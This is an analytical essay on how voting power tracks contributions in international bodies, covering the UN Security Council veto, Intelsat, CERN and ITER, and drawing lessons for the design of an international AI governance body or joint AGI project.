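Article 23 gives the Council fifteen members, five of them permanent. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and none can serve two terms in a row. The Assembly is supposed to consider first what a candidate contributes to peace and security, and then geographical balance, but these criteria don't apply to the permanent members.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each Council member has one vote, and any nine votes decide a procedural matter, such as the agenda or an invitation to speak. In September 1950, when seven votes were enough, the Council voted 7 to 3 to invite a representative of the People's Republic of China. Two permanent members voted against, but the invitation stood because the Council had classed it as procedural, according to *Article 27*, an official UN record of the Council's practice.

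Decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". One negative vote from a permanent member therefore defeats a resolution that the other fourteen members support. The veto applies to sanctions and the use of force, as well as to investigations, the admission of new UN members and the choice of Secretary-General. Despite the Charter's wording, an abstention does not block a resolution, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* notes that the Council adopted a resolution in 2020 with France as the only permanent member in favour.

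A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on how to settle it peacefully. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) points out that this rule applies to permanent and elected members alike. But it does not apply to votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto coercion against itself. The duty to abstain has also fallen into disuse.

Articles 108 and 109 of the UN Charter allow any permanent member to block changes to this arrangement. Two thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and then two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify it. If 192 states ratified an amendment that abolished the veto and France did not, the amendment would fail. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. But all five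 would still have to ratify any amendment the conference proposed.

### Voting power on the Council

The Shapley–Shubik index gives each permanent member about 19.6 percent of the voting power and each elected member about 0.19 percent, a ratio of 105 to 1. In a random order of arrival, an elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members are among the first eight. The probability of that is

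C(8,5) / C(15,5) = 56 / 3,003 ≈ 1.86%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. The ten elected members share this 1.86 percent equally. In all other orders, the last permanent member to arrive is pivotal, so the five share the remaining 98.14 percent.

| Measure | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 1.7% |
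| Power to prevent action | 100% | 9.9% |
| Power to initiate action | 2.7% | 0.3% |

By the Banzhaf index, a permanent member has only about 10 times the power of an elected one. This is probably the better measure here, because the members who pass a resolution have no prize to divide among themselves. The last two rows use Coleman's measures, which separate the power to block a resolution from the power to pass one. A permanent member can block any resolution, but to pass one it needs the support of four elected members and the consent of the other four permanent members.

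All these figures treat an abstention as a vote against, so they understate the importance of elected members when permanent members abstain. In 2020, France was the only permanent member to vote for the resolution, so it needed the votes of at least eight of the ten elected members to pass. Any seven elected members can also block a resolution by withholding their votes. States receive more aid while they hold elected seats, which would be hard to explain if their votes were nearly worthless.

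### The bargain of 1944 and 1945

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, required unanimity for most decisions, so up to 15 states held a veto in its Council and up to 58 in its Assembly. The United States never joined, and Japan, Germany and Italy left. The Allied governments that planned the UN wanted fewer states to have a veto and all the strongest states to be members. In December 1943, US President Franklin Roosevelt told Americans that no aggressor could start another world war as long as four countries with great military power, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, stuck together.

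The American, British, Chinese and Soviet governments agreed early on that they should have vetoes. According to James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, they disagreed about whether a state could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Under the American, British and Chinese drafts, it could not. The Soviet Union, which expected to have no friends on the Council and resented its expulsion from the League, insisted that it could. Talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington ended in autumn 1944 without settling the question. By January 1945 Roosevelt had doubts about the American position, and worried about a dispute with Mexico in which the United States would have no vote. At Yalta in February, he, Churchill and Stalin agreed that parties to a dispute would have to abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully.

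About fifty delegations met in San Francisco that April to complete the Charter. Many of the smaller states objected that the veto violated the sovereign equality the great powers had proclaimed during the war, but most of them asked for much less than abolition. *Dispute Over Veto*, a press report from that May, describes them as ready to accept a veto over force and sanctions, even when one of the five was the aggressor. They wanted to remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, did not mind a veto in "a shooting-match", since the great powers would do the fighting, but he opposed one on "a talking match".

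According to *Voting Procedure*, another press report from that month, the small states had enough votes to win this point. They also had an opportunity because the great powers had not agreed on what the veto covered. In *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, a cable to their government in Canberra, Forde and Evatt (1945) reported that New Zealand had asked the sponsors to explain the Yalta formula and that only Britain had replied. The British delegate personally thought the veto could not stop an inquiry into a dispute. The smaller states then submitted a list of 23 questions.

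The sponsors' joint answer in June was stricter than the British delegate's. The sponsors argued that an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to cover the investigation too. They added that the permanent members could not be expected to act on decisions they had not agreed to, given their primary responsibility for keeping the peace. They also pointed out that the five could not act by themselves, and that five of the six elected members could block them. The Soviet Union had wanted a veto even over discussion, but Stalin dropped this demand after an American envoy raised it with him in Moscow.

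The US senator Tom Connally made the plainest argument for exchanging contributions for control. He argued that the United States would have to supply most of the resources and manpower, so it should keep the right to refuse. He also said his country could instead make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". Then he tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates and told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter.

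Australia's amendment to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Evatt (1945) noted in *Evatt to Chifley*, a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, that Belgium, Canada and India had abstained despite declaring support for Australia's general position. The committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. The smaller states had secured free discussion and a procedure for reviewing the Charter, and they had recently seen the League of Nations operate without the United States. According to Harry Truman, who had become president in April, the US Senate would not have approved a charter without the veto. The Senate approved the Charter, which included the veto, by 89 votes to 2.

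### How well the case fits V2

Koremenos and colleagues use the Council as their leading example of V2, the conjecture that control becomes more unequal as contributors do. Connally's remarks fit the conjecture closely, as does the behaviour of the states that disliked the veto but would not vote to remove it. Nobody can be sure the threat to stay out was real, but the smaller states had good reason to believe it because the US Senate had rejected the League of Nations.

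The theory fits less well when applied to each of the five permanent members. China and France contributed far less than the United States or the Soviet Union in 1945 but received the same veto. James argues that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The United States promoted China as a counterweight in Asia, and Britain promoted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe. France had at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat. China and France owe their vetoes more to the wishes of the leading contributors than to what they could contribute themselves.

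The Soviet Union also demanded a veto because it expected to lose most votes, and a government in that position wants a veto regardless of how much it contributes. This reason is closer to V3, the conjecture about protection against unwanted outcomes.

The main contribution, armed forces for the Council, was never provided in the promised form. Under Article 43, UN members were to make forces available to the Council through special agreements, and the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members were to advise on their use. In the late 1940s the five could not agree on the size and composition of these forces, and no state has ever concluded such an agreement. The Charter gave the permanent members their vetoes from the start and did not make the vetoes conditional on supplying the forces.

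### Fixed control and changing contributions

States' contributions have changed considerably since the five permanent seats were established in 1945. The table gives each state's share of world military spending in 2024, of assessed payments to the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027, and of world population. The figures are rounded from estimates by the UN and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

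| State or group | Military spending | UN budget | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 22% | 4% |
| China | 12% | 20% | 17% |
| Russia | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| France | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Germany | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| India | 3% | 1% | 18% |
| Japan | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| Brazil | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Africa (54 states) | 2% | 1% | 19% |

Germany and India each spent slightly more on their armed forces than the United Kingdom or France. Germany and Japan are each due to pay more to the UN than any permanent member except the United States and China. India has the world's largest population and is one of the main suppliers of UN peacekeepers. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but no permanent seat.

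Large shifts in countries' shares of the UN's regular budget have not given Japan a veto or altered China's. In 2000 Japan's share was about 20 percent, more than those of Britain, France, Russia and China combined, and China's was about 1 percent. China now owes 20 percent and Japan 7. The United States paid about 40 percent in the UN's first years and now owes 22 percent.

Some measures favour the five permanent members over the claimants. The five own more than 95 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, and they pay a surcharge on peacekeeping costs because of their special responsibility for security. If a seat is meant to reflect the ability to start a catastrophic war, the 1945 list fits the present better than the budget figures suggest. But only the United States was close to having nuclear weapons when the Charter was signed, so the match is partly luck.

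Two permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment to the UN Charter, and Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. After the Chinese civil war, the government of the Republic of China controlled little more than Taiwan, yet it held China's seat and veto for another 22 years, until the General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative in 1971. Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 with the support of other former Soviet republics, though it had only about half the Soviet Union's population. Both seats went to the government or state accepted as the legal successor, and neither successor had to show that it could contribute what its predecessor had.

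### The enlargement of 1965

The Council has grown once. Between 1945 and 1963, UN membership more than doubled, mainly because of decolonisation, but the new African and Asian members had little chance of a seat. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raise the required majority from seven votes to nine. According to the United Nations, the amendments took effect on 31 August 1965.

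The Republic of China was the only permanent member to vote for the enlargement in the Assembly. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified it within two years. A large majority can therefore get reluctant permanent members to accept a reform, at least when it takes little power from them. The enlargement left every veto in place. It raised the number of elected members from six to ten, but their combined share of power under the Shapley–Shubik index rose only from 1.3 to 1.9 percent, and each permanent member's share fell only from 19.7 to 19.6 percent.

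### Rival plans for reform

Three groups of states put forward the main plans in 2005, and their disagreements have changed little since. The G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) support one another's claims to permanent seats. Uniting for Consensus includes several of their regional rivals, such as Pakistan, Italy, Argentina and South Korea. The African Union wants at least two permanent seats for Africa. It opposes the veto in principle, but argues that new permanent members should have it as long as the existing ones do.

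| Plan of 2005 | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Total members | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | 6 | 4 | 25 | Not for at least 15 years |
| Uniting for Consensus | 0 | 10 | 25 | Does not apply |
| African Union | 6 | 5 | 26 | Yes |

Giving more countries a veto would make representation fairer, but the Council would pass fewer proposals. If each veto holder independently objected to one proposal in ten, 59 percent of proposals would escape a veto with five holders, and 31 percent would with eleven. The G4's compromise avoids this problem for a time but creates two ranks of permanent members.

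Uniting for Consensus objects to permanent seats in principle. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026) reports that the group still wants elected seats with longer terms. A state in such a seat would have to keep persuading other governments that it deserved to stay. The group's members also have a clear interest in keeping their neighbours out of permanent seats, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

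Talks on Security Council reform remain stuck. In July 2026 the General Assembly again deferred them to its next session (IANS, *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group*, 2026). India complained that 17 rounds had produced nothing concrete (Pandey, *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*, 2026). In September the G4's foreign ministers called the process "largely ineffective" after 18 years and said they would take the issue to other forums. They also want negotiations on an actual text and a single model to present with other reform groups (IANS, *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process*, 2026). The ministers also backed a permanent African seat (allAfrica, *Brazil, Germany, 2 Others Back Permanent African Seat On UN Security Council*, 2026).

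The G4 says that most UN members support adding both permanent and non-permanent seats. Yokota (2026), in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, warns against confusing political support with adoption or ratification. Even if the three groups agreed on a text and won 129 votes in the Assembly, any permanent member could block it by not ratifying it. Because the groups disagree, the five permanent members do not have to refuse openly.

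In April 2022, the General Assembly decided, on a proposal led by Liechtenstein, to debate any veto within ten working days. The vetoing state can explain itself there but does not have to, and the Assembly cannot overturn the veto. Under a 1950 resolution, the Assembly can recommend, but not order, collective measures when the Council is deadlocked. The 2022 rule does not cover cases in which sponsors drop a draft because they expect a veto. Security Council Report (2026) calls this the pocket veto and discusses how to document it.

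### What the veto prevented

Defenders of the veto argue that it kept the great powers inside the organisation and stopped the Council from ordering action that one of them would have resisted by force. Japan's departure from the League supports the first claim. In 1931 Japan used its veto in the League's Council against a resolution on its invasion of Manchuria. In 1933 the Assembly condemned Japan under a procedure that excluded its vote, and Japan announced its withdrawal a month later. The Soviet boycott of 1950, which began over China's seat, is further evidence. While the Soviet delegate was away, the Council backed the defence of South Korea. He returned in August and resumed using the veto.

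No permanent member has ever left the UN, but this is weak evidence that the veto keeps them in, because states without vetoes have stayed too. Only Indonesia has withdrawn, in 1965, and it returned the following year. Still, the permanent members have better outside options than most states, and O'Neill and Peleg argue that large states with too little voting power may take part less or try to undo decisions behind the scenes. The second part of the defence is strong for decisions about force, because a Council order to fight Russia or the United States would either fail or start a war between nuclear powers.

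Critics of the veto point to cases where it kept the Council from acting. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. James cites the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, who argues that vetoes, or the threat of them, account for much of the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities in places such as Syria, Darfur and Myanmar. In many such cases the proposed measure was an investigation, a referral to a court or a condemnation, which would not have required anyone to fight a great power.

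The argument that a veto keeps great powers from fighting the Council therefore supports a veto over force, and perhaps over severe sanctions, but not over inquiries. Australia proposed roughly this in 1945. It is uncertain whether the great powers would have refused to join the UN with a veto limited in this way. Stalin gave up the veto over discussion in a single conversation, which suggests that at least some of their demands were negotiable.

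### Permanent seats in an AI body

If the defenders are right, an AI body should give some blocking power to states that could defeat its decisions by refusing to comply. Judging by today's compute, those states are the United States and perhaps China. The defenders' argument does not justify extra vetoes for their allies, like those granted in 1945. The blocking power also need only cover binding measures that such a state would resist, such as an order to shut down its data centres. If the critics are right, the same state should have no veto over inspections, published findings or decisions about whether it has broken a rule, because it has the most to hide in these cases.

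Making such seats permanent would be riskier than it was at the UN, where it took decades for the main contributors to differ much from the permanent members chosen in 1945. If world AI compute kept growing about 3.3-fold a year and a state with 2 percent of it increased its own compute fivefold a year, that state would have more than 10 percent after four years. A council based on 2026 compute could be out of date before its members finished ratifying the treaty. Falling costs could also bring dangerous systems within reach of states that hold no seat.

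The founders of an AI body could reduce this risk by limiting how long a state keeps its seat without review. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, a permanent seat continues unless its holder agrees to give it up. A seat in an AI body could instead expire after five years unless the other members voted to renew it, or pass to another state under a test of technical standing. A leading state that expects to stay ahead would lose little by accepting renewal, since the others would still need it. A leading state that expects to fall behind has the strongest reason to demand a permanent seat, but it is also the state to which the others have the least reason to grant one. If the other members must concede a veto to get the leading state to join, they can still refuse to let it veto amendments about its own seat.

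## Votes tied to investment in Intelsat, CERN and ITER

In 1964 the United States founded Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States took a majority of the votes but promised to renegotiate them, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council received their vetoes with no end date.

Governments have also pooled resources to build a technology through CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Members of Intelsat, CERN and ITER all pay very unequal shares, but the three consortia link payments to votes differently.

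| Body | What members pay | How they vote | When payment shares change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Fixed quotas of the capital costs, based on expected use | Votes equal to quota | Newcomers reduce every founder's quota in proportion |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | A share of the capital equal to their share of use | Weighted by use on the Board, up to 40 percent; equal votes elsewhere | Votes change every year, and members compensate one another |
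| CERN | A share of the budget based on national income | One vote each | Votes stay the same |
| ITER | Fixed shares, mostly in equipment | Unanimity on major matters, weighted votes on others | Any change needs unanimity |

### Why the United States wanted partners

The fullest comparison of Intelsat with a possible AI project is Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. They argue that the United States could have built a satellite system alone. No European government had a launcher, and COMSAT, the private company that Congress created in 1962 to develop the system, raised $200 million from investors.

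The United States sought partners for Intelsat mainly for political reasons. It was losing the space race and hoped for a quick victory over the Soviet Union, preferably one that brought American television and telephone links to poor countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network for rich countries only. Cowhey and Aronson call Intelsat "a child of U.S. diplomacy" in *Great Satellite Shootout*. Some cooperation was unavoidable because other states had to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies.

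European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. Both they and Washington expected the American lead to shrink. In a February 1964 position paper, included in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, officials wrote that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". They predicted that Europe would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. COMSAT preferred to deal with governments one at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together.

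### The interim agreement of 1964

Each Intelsat member had a quota that set its share of the costs, its share of satellite ownership and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the quotas of 19 prospective members and estimates the total cost at $200 million.

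| Member | Quota and votes | Share of the $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122.0 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million |
| Italy | 2.2 | $4.4 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0 million |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | $4.0 million |
| Ten others | 5.7 | $11.4 million |

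Hadshar and MacAskill put the American share at 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The treaty's figure is 61.0, and the quotas add up to 100 only with that number. The minimum depends on it too. Later members could receive at most 17 percent in total, and each founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room for them. A founder would therefore keep at least 83 percent of its original quota:

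61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6

60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9

With 61.0 percent, the United States was certain to keep its majority. With 60.1 percent, it could have lost it.

Ordinary matters needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT, which cast the American votes, could pass them alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and user charges, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States started with 61 of the 100 votes, so these decisions initially needed 73.5. It could block any of them, because the other members had only 39 votes. But it needed some European support to pass one, because Canada, Australia and Japan, the other founders outside Europe, had 8.5 votes between them.

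The required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if the members had not agreed after 60 days on certain decisions about the first satellites, such as their type, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply exactly the votes the United States needed, so a united Europe could delay these decisions for two months but not stop them. The United States had insisted on including the three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

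New members could upset this balance. Suppose newcomers from outside Europe held a fraction x of the votes and sided with the United States. Together with Canada, Australia and Japan, they would have 8.5(1 − x) + 100x votes. This reaches 12.5 when x is about 4.4 percent, after which a united Europe could not block any of the fourteen kinds of decision. Europe had some protection against this because approving a newcomer's quota was one of the fourteen kinds.

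COMSAT also managed the system. It drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose most contractors, though contracts above $500,000 needed the members' approval. The US government could tell COMSAT how to vote. In a document from the National Archives, an official recommended instructing it to oppose a proposal on regional satellite systems.

### The settlement of 1973

The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which opened in Washington in February 1969. The United States wanted an assembly of all members to have a minor role and COMSAT to remain manager, at least for the time being (*INTELSAT Conference Issues*). Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation for much of the talks, recalled that they took 27 months, during which membership grew from 69 to 79 states (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985).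 Japan and Australia produced the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970. The new agreements took effect in February 1973.

Intelsat's Operating Agreement (Aerospace Corporation copy, 2021) replaced fixed quotas with investment shares based on actual use. Every March, Intelsat recalculated each member's share from the charges that member had paid over the previous six months. Members whose shares rose compensated those whose shares fell. If Intelsat's assets were worth $400 million, for example, a member whose share rose from 2 to 3 percent would pay $4 million.

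Intelsat members had less reason for exaggerating their satellite use than members of an AI institution would have for exaggerating their compute. A government that wanted more votes had to buy more satellite service and then contribute more of the capital. The voting formula also excluded some kinds of domestic use, so a large country could not gain votes simply by routing all its domestic traffic through the satellites.

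The Board of Governors, which approved designs, budgets, contracts and charges, used weighted voting. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. This helped the smallest members most in relative terms. If the largest member accounted for 52 percent of use and the Board had 20 other governors, each of the others would receive an extra 0.6 percentage points. A governor with 1 percent would then have 1.6 percent, and one with 10 percent would have 10.6 percent.

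A decision of substance needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could prevent the first but not the second, so it needed three other governors to join it in blocking a decision. It had less power to block decisions there than at the IMF, where it can block major decisions alone with less than 17 percent of the votes.

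Intelsat's two larger bodies gave all their members equal votes and required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, which dealt with broad policy, amendments and members that broke the rules. The telecommunications companies and agencies that held the shares sat in the Meeting of Signatories, which set general rules on access and charges. Hadshar and MacAskill describe voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted, but the official text in the United Nations Treaty Series gives each signatory one vote. The Board made most decisions about money and equipment.

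COMSAT continued to run the satellites under contract for six years before a director general answerable to the Board took over management. The United States also gave up its demand for a single global system. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), as published by Dipublico, requires members that plan a separate international system to consult the Assembly, which judges whether the system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and satellites used solely for national security are exempt.

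The negotiators argued over what would happen if a motion in favour of a separate system won a majority in the Assembly but not two thirds. According to a letter in US State Department records, the US delegation and others thought this would count as a finding against the system, but not everyone agreed. This mattered because Washington had given European governments assurances about what it would do after a negative finding.

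### Why Washington gave up control

The United States could legally have held out, because the interim agreement remained in force until a permanent one replaced it. A failed conference would have left the American majority in place. According to Washburn, COMSAT was willing to compromise because its managers saw that more countries would keep joining Intelsat, and that an organisation of this size could not remain an American one. They wanted a settlement that would work for both COMSAT and Intelsat.

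Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that the United States also accepted fewer votes because it cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the Earth. These needed cheaper ground stations than the lower satellites AT&T had been developing, so they suited poor countries better. By the time the main talks began in 1969, Intelsat had chosen them and was reaching global coverage, and control over later decisions mattered less. Because the 40 percent cap applied to votes and not to ownership, COMSAT could also give up votes without giving up its return on capital.

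Refusing to compromise would also have been risky, because members could leave on three months' notice and Europe was planning its own satellites. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy uses Intelsat as one of the cases for his theory that institutions change more readily when they face competition from others. The theory helps explain why vote shares changed so much more easily at Intelsat than at the IMF, since governments in financial trouble had few alternatives to the IMF.

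Competition later ended Intelsat in its original form. European and Arab regional systems began operating in the 1980s, the US government allowed private American competitors in 1984, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat charged all users the same rates for the same kind of service, so competition on busy routes between rich countries also lowered prices for poor countries. Rich members had less and less reason to support this arrangement, particularly after the Cold War. *Communication Breakdown* reports that Congress mandated privatisation in 2000 and that it began in 2001.

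A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to protect the public interest in the network. According to its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), ITSO's Assembly still decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. ITSO's *Coordinator Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2026) notes that Intelsat agreed in 2024 to a $3.1 billion takeover by SES, another satellite operator.

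### CERN's equal votes

CERN's members fund its budget roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Germany pays about a fifth, the United Kingdom about 15 percent, France about 14 percent and Italy about 10 percent, while the smallest members pay well under 1 percent each. Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council. There were 25 members in 2025, so the thirteen that paid least could form a simple majority while providing little more than a tenth of the budget.

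CERN decides most questions by simple majority, but its Convention sets higher thresholds for those that matter most to large contributors. Approving the budget takes two thirds of the members voting. Setting the scale of contributions and appointing the director general take two thirds of all members. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, and amendments to the Convention need every member's acceptance. With 25 members voting, any nine can block a budget, but the few largest contributors cannot do so by themselves.

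Large contributors also have influence beyond their formal votes because they can withdraw their money. In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 members supported building the Large Hadron Collider, now the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Germany and the United Kingdom held back because of the cost. The other members left the vote open instead of going ahead without them, and the Council approved the project that December, after the host states, France and Switzerland, offered extra contributions. Two years later Germany, which provided a fifth of the funding, asked to pay less, and the Council cut the whole budget.

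Large contributors to CERN also give up little by accepting equal votes. CERN's Convention excludes military work and requires the organization to publish its results, so a majority of small states could not use their votes to keep profits or secrets from a large contributor such as Germany. Every member can easily check whether it is paying a fair share by comparing contributions with national income. Even the largest European states could not easily afford such accelerators alone, so their alternatives to CERN are poor. The United States, which could build large accelerators of its own, contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors without becoming a member, and received access for its physicists but no vote.

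### ITER's mixture of unanimity and weighted votes

ITER has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. During construction, the EU pays five elevenths of the cost, or 45.5 percent, and each of the others pays one eleventh, or 9.1 percent. The members agreed to split operating costs more evenly, with 34 percent for the EU, 13 percent each for Japan and the United States, and 10 percent each for the other four.

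About nine tenths of the construction contributions are in kind. Members make magnets, sections of the reactor vessel and other components, and receive credit for them at values agreed in advance. If a component costs twice its agreed value, the member that makes it pays the difference but receives no extra credit. This arrangement lets governments spend most of the money at home while their firms learn to build fusion equipment. It also means nobody knows exactly what the reactor costs.

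According to Forethought, ITER's members must agree unanimously on the budget, the choice of director general, changes to cost-sharing, new members and amendments to the treaty. They also needed unanimity to adopt the weighted voting system. Weighted votes decide most other matters if the members cannot reach consensus. Forethought reports that the EU holds 45 percent of these votes and each other member holds 10 percent, which appear to be their rounded shares of the construction cost.

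Under these weights, the EU would have five elevenths of the votes and the other six members one eleventh each. If a simple majority were enough, the EU would need only one partner to pass a proposal, and all six others would have to unite to defeat it. Its Banzhaf share would be 62/74, or 84 percent. But decisions on the budget and other major questions must be unanimous, so India and South Korea can each block them just as the EU can, although each pays only a fifth as much.

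ITER is far behind schedule. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. In 2024, ITER's managers announced a plan to begin research operations in 2034 and use the reactor's full fusion fuel from 2039. The managers also added €5 billion to a cost estimate that had reached about €20 billion.

Some of this delay comes from how the members share control and work. An outside management review in 2013 criticised slow decisions and weak central authority. Each member had its own agency to supply its components, so the director general could not simply order a change when two parts didn't fit. In 2015 a new director general, Bernard Bigot, obtained a reserve fund and more authority over the agencies, and progress improved for some years. The budget required unanimity, so any member could delay new money, and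 several needed approval from their own legislatures.

Some of ITER's problems had little to do with voting. The reactor is the first of its size, early designs were incomplete, the pandemic interrupted manufacturing, and engineers later found defects in parts of the vessel and its cooling pipes. A weighted vote could have settled a budget dispute faster, but it could not have repaired those defects. Dividing the work among seven members probably did more harm than the voting rule, though both came from a wish to give every member a substantial role.

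### How well the three cases fit V2

Intelsat provides the best support so far for V2, the conjecture that control becomes more unequal as contributions do. In 1964 the United States was to pay 61 percent of the costs and received 61 percent of the votes. Both shares fell as other countries used the satellites more. But Washburn recalled that COMSAT still had more than half of the use and ownership when negotiators set the 40 percent cap, which reduced American control below the American contribution. The growth in membership, the promise of 1964 and Europe's improving alternatives explain the cap better than V2 alone does.

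CERN's formal rules are a clear counterexample to V2, since some states pay more than a hundred times as much as others but have the same vote. V2 fits CERN better if control includes the influence Germany and the United Kingdom used over the Large Hadron Collider. But a scholar who looks for informal control only where the votes don't fit the conjecture can make almost any organisation fit it.

ITER fits V2 on ordinary matters but not on the main ones. It also shows that a large contributor may want something besides votes. The EU paid the largest share partly because it got the reactor's site. Japan, which had also wanted the site, received a larger share of the staff and contracts than its payments would have earned, research facilities at home, and European support for a Japanese director general.

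The size of the largest contributor's share and how good its alternatives to cooperation are seem to matter more than inequality in general. The United States paid most of Intelsat's costs and could have built the system alone. Germany pays a fifth of CERN's budget and has no comparable alternative. The EU pays nearly half of ITER's construction costs but needed the other members' money and expertise. Three cases are too few to establish this pattern, and because governments succeeded in creating all three bodies, the cases provide little evidence of how often similar negotiations fail.

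### How far Intelsat resembles an AI project

Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat is a promising model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that Intelsat quickly gave the United States primary control and its allies real influence. A small group of founders reached the interim agreement only two years after the American law of 1962, leaving the hardest questions for later. They do not claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

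The most serious difference identified between Intelsat and an AI project is military value. Armed forces could have their own satellites while Intelsat carried commercial traffic. Even so, when the US government proposed in 1964 that its military share COMSAT's system, Sweden and Austria reportedly answered that they could not join a system that reserved half its capacity for military use. The same advanced AI model might both write commercial software and plan cyberattacks, and its owner cannot separate the two abilities. A national security exemption like Intelsat's could therefore allow each member to keep its most capable systems outside the project.

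Hadshar and MacAskill suggest limiting membership to close allies, or giving only a few founders full access to the technology. This would make secrecy easier, but leaving out China could intensify the race with it. They acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

Intelsat's approach to secrecy is more useful. Members could use inventions from its jointly funded work without paying royalties, but the 1964 agreement excluded inventions relating to launchers, which could also carry nuclear weapons. The copy of the agreement in the Supreme Court E-Library also excludes most launcher development costs from the costs members shared. An AI project could similarly let all its members use a model but give only a few access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The others would then depend on those few, as Intelsat's European members depended on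 American rockets. Several of those European members spent the next decade building their own rockets.

Intelsat's profit incentive would apply in part to an AI project. Intelsat could tie votes to use because its members paid for a service, and an AI project could likewise measure use from its bills. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that AGI's much larger benefits would make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. But larger benefits would also make control more valuable and leaving more tempting. Intelsat had a near-monopoly for more than a decade, partly because the United States prohibited launches of rival communications satellites from its territory. A government would have to restrain or absorb several of the world's richest companies to give an AI project the same advantage.

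The United States had 61 percent of Intelsat's original votes and hosts about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. If members of an AI project had votes in proportion to their compute and kept Intelsat's rule of 12.5 extra votes, the rule would restrain the United States more than it did at Intelsat. The United States would need 45 percent of the other members' votes, compared with 32 percent in 1964. Without the support of China, which has about 10 percent of the compute, it would need 12.5 of the remaining 18 votes. A 40 percent cap would take away almost half of its votes, a much larger concession than the one it made in 1971.

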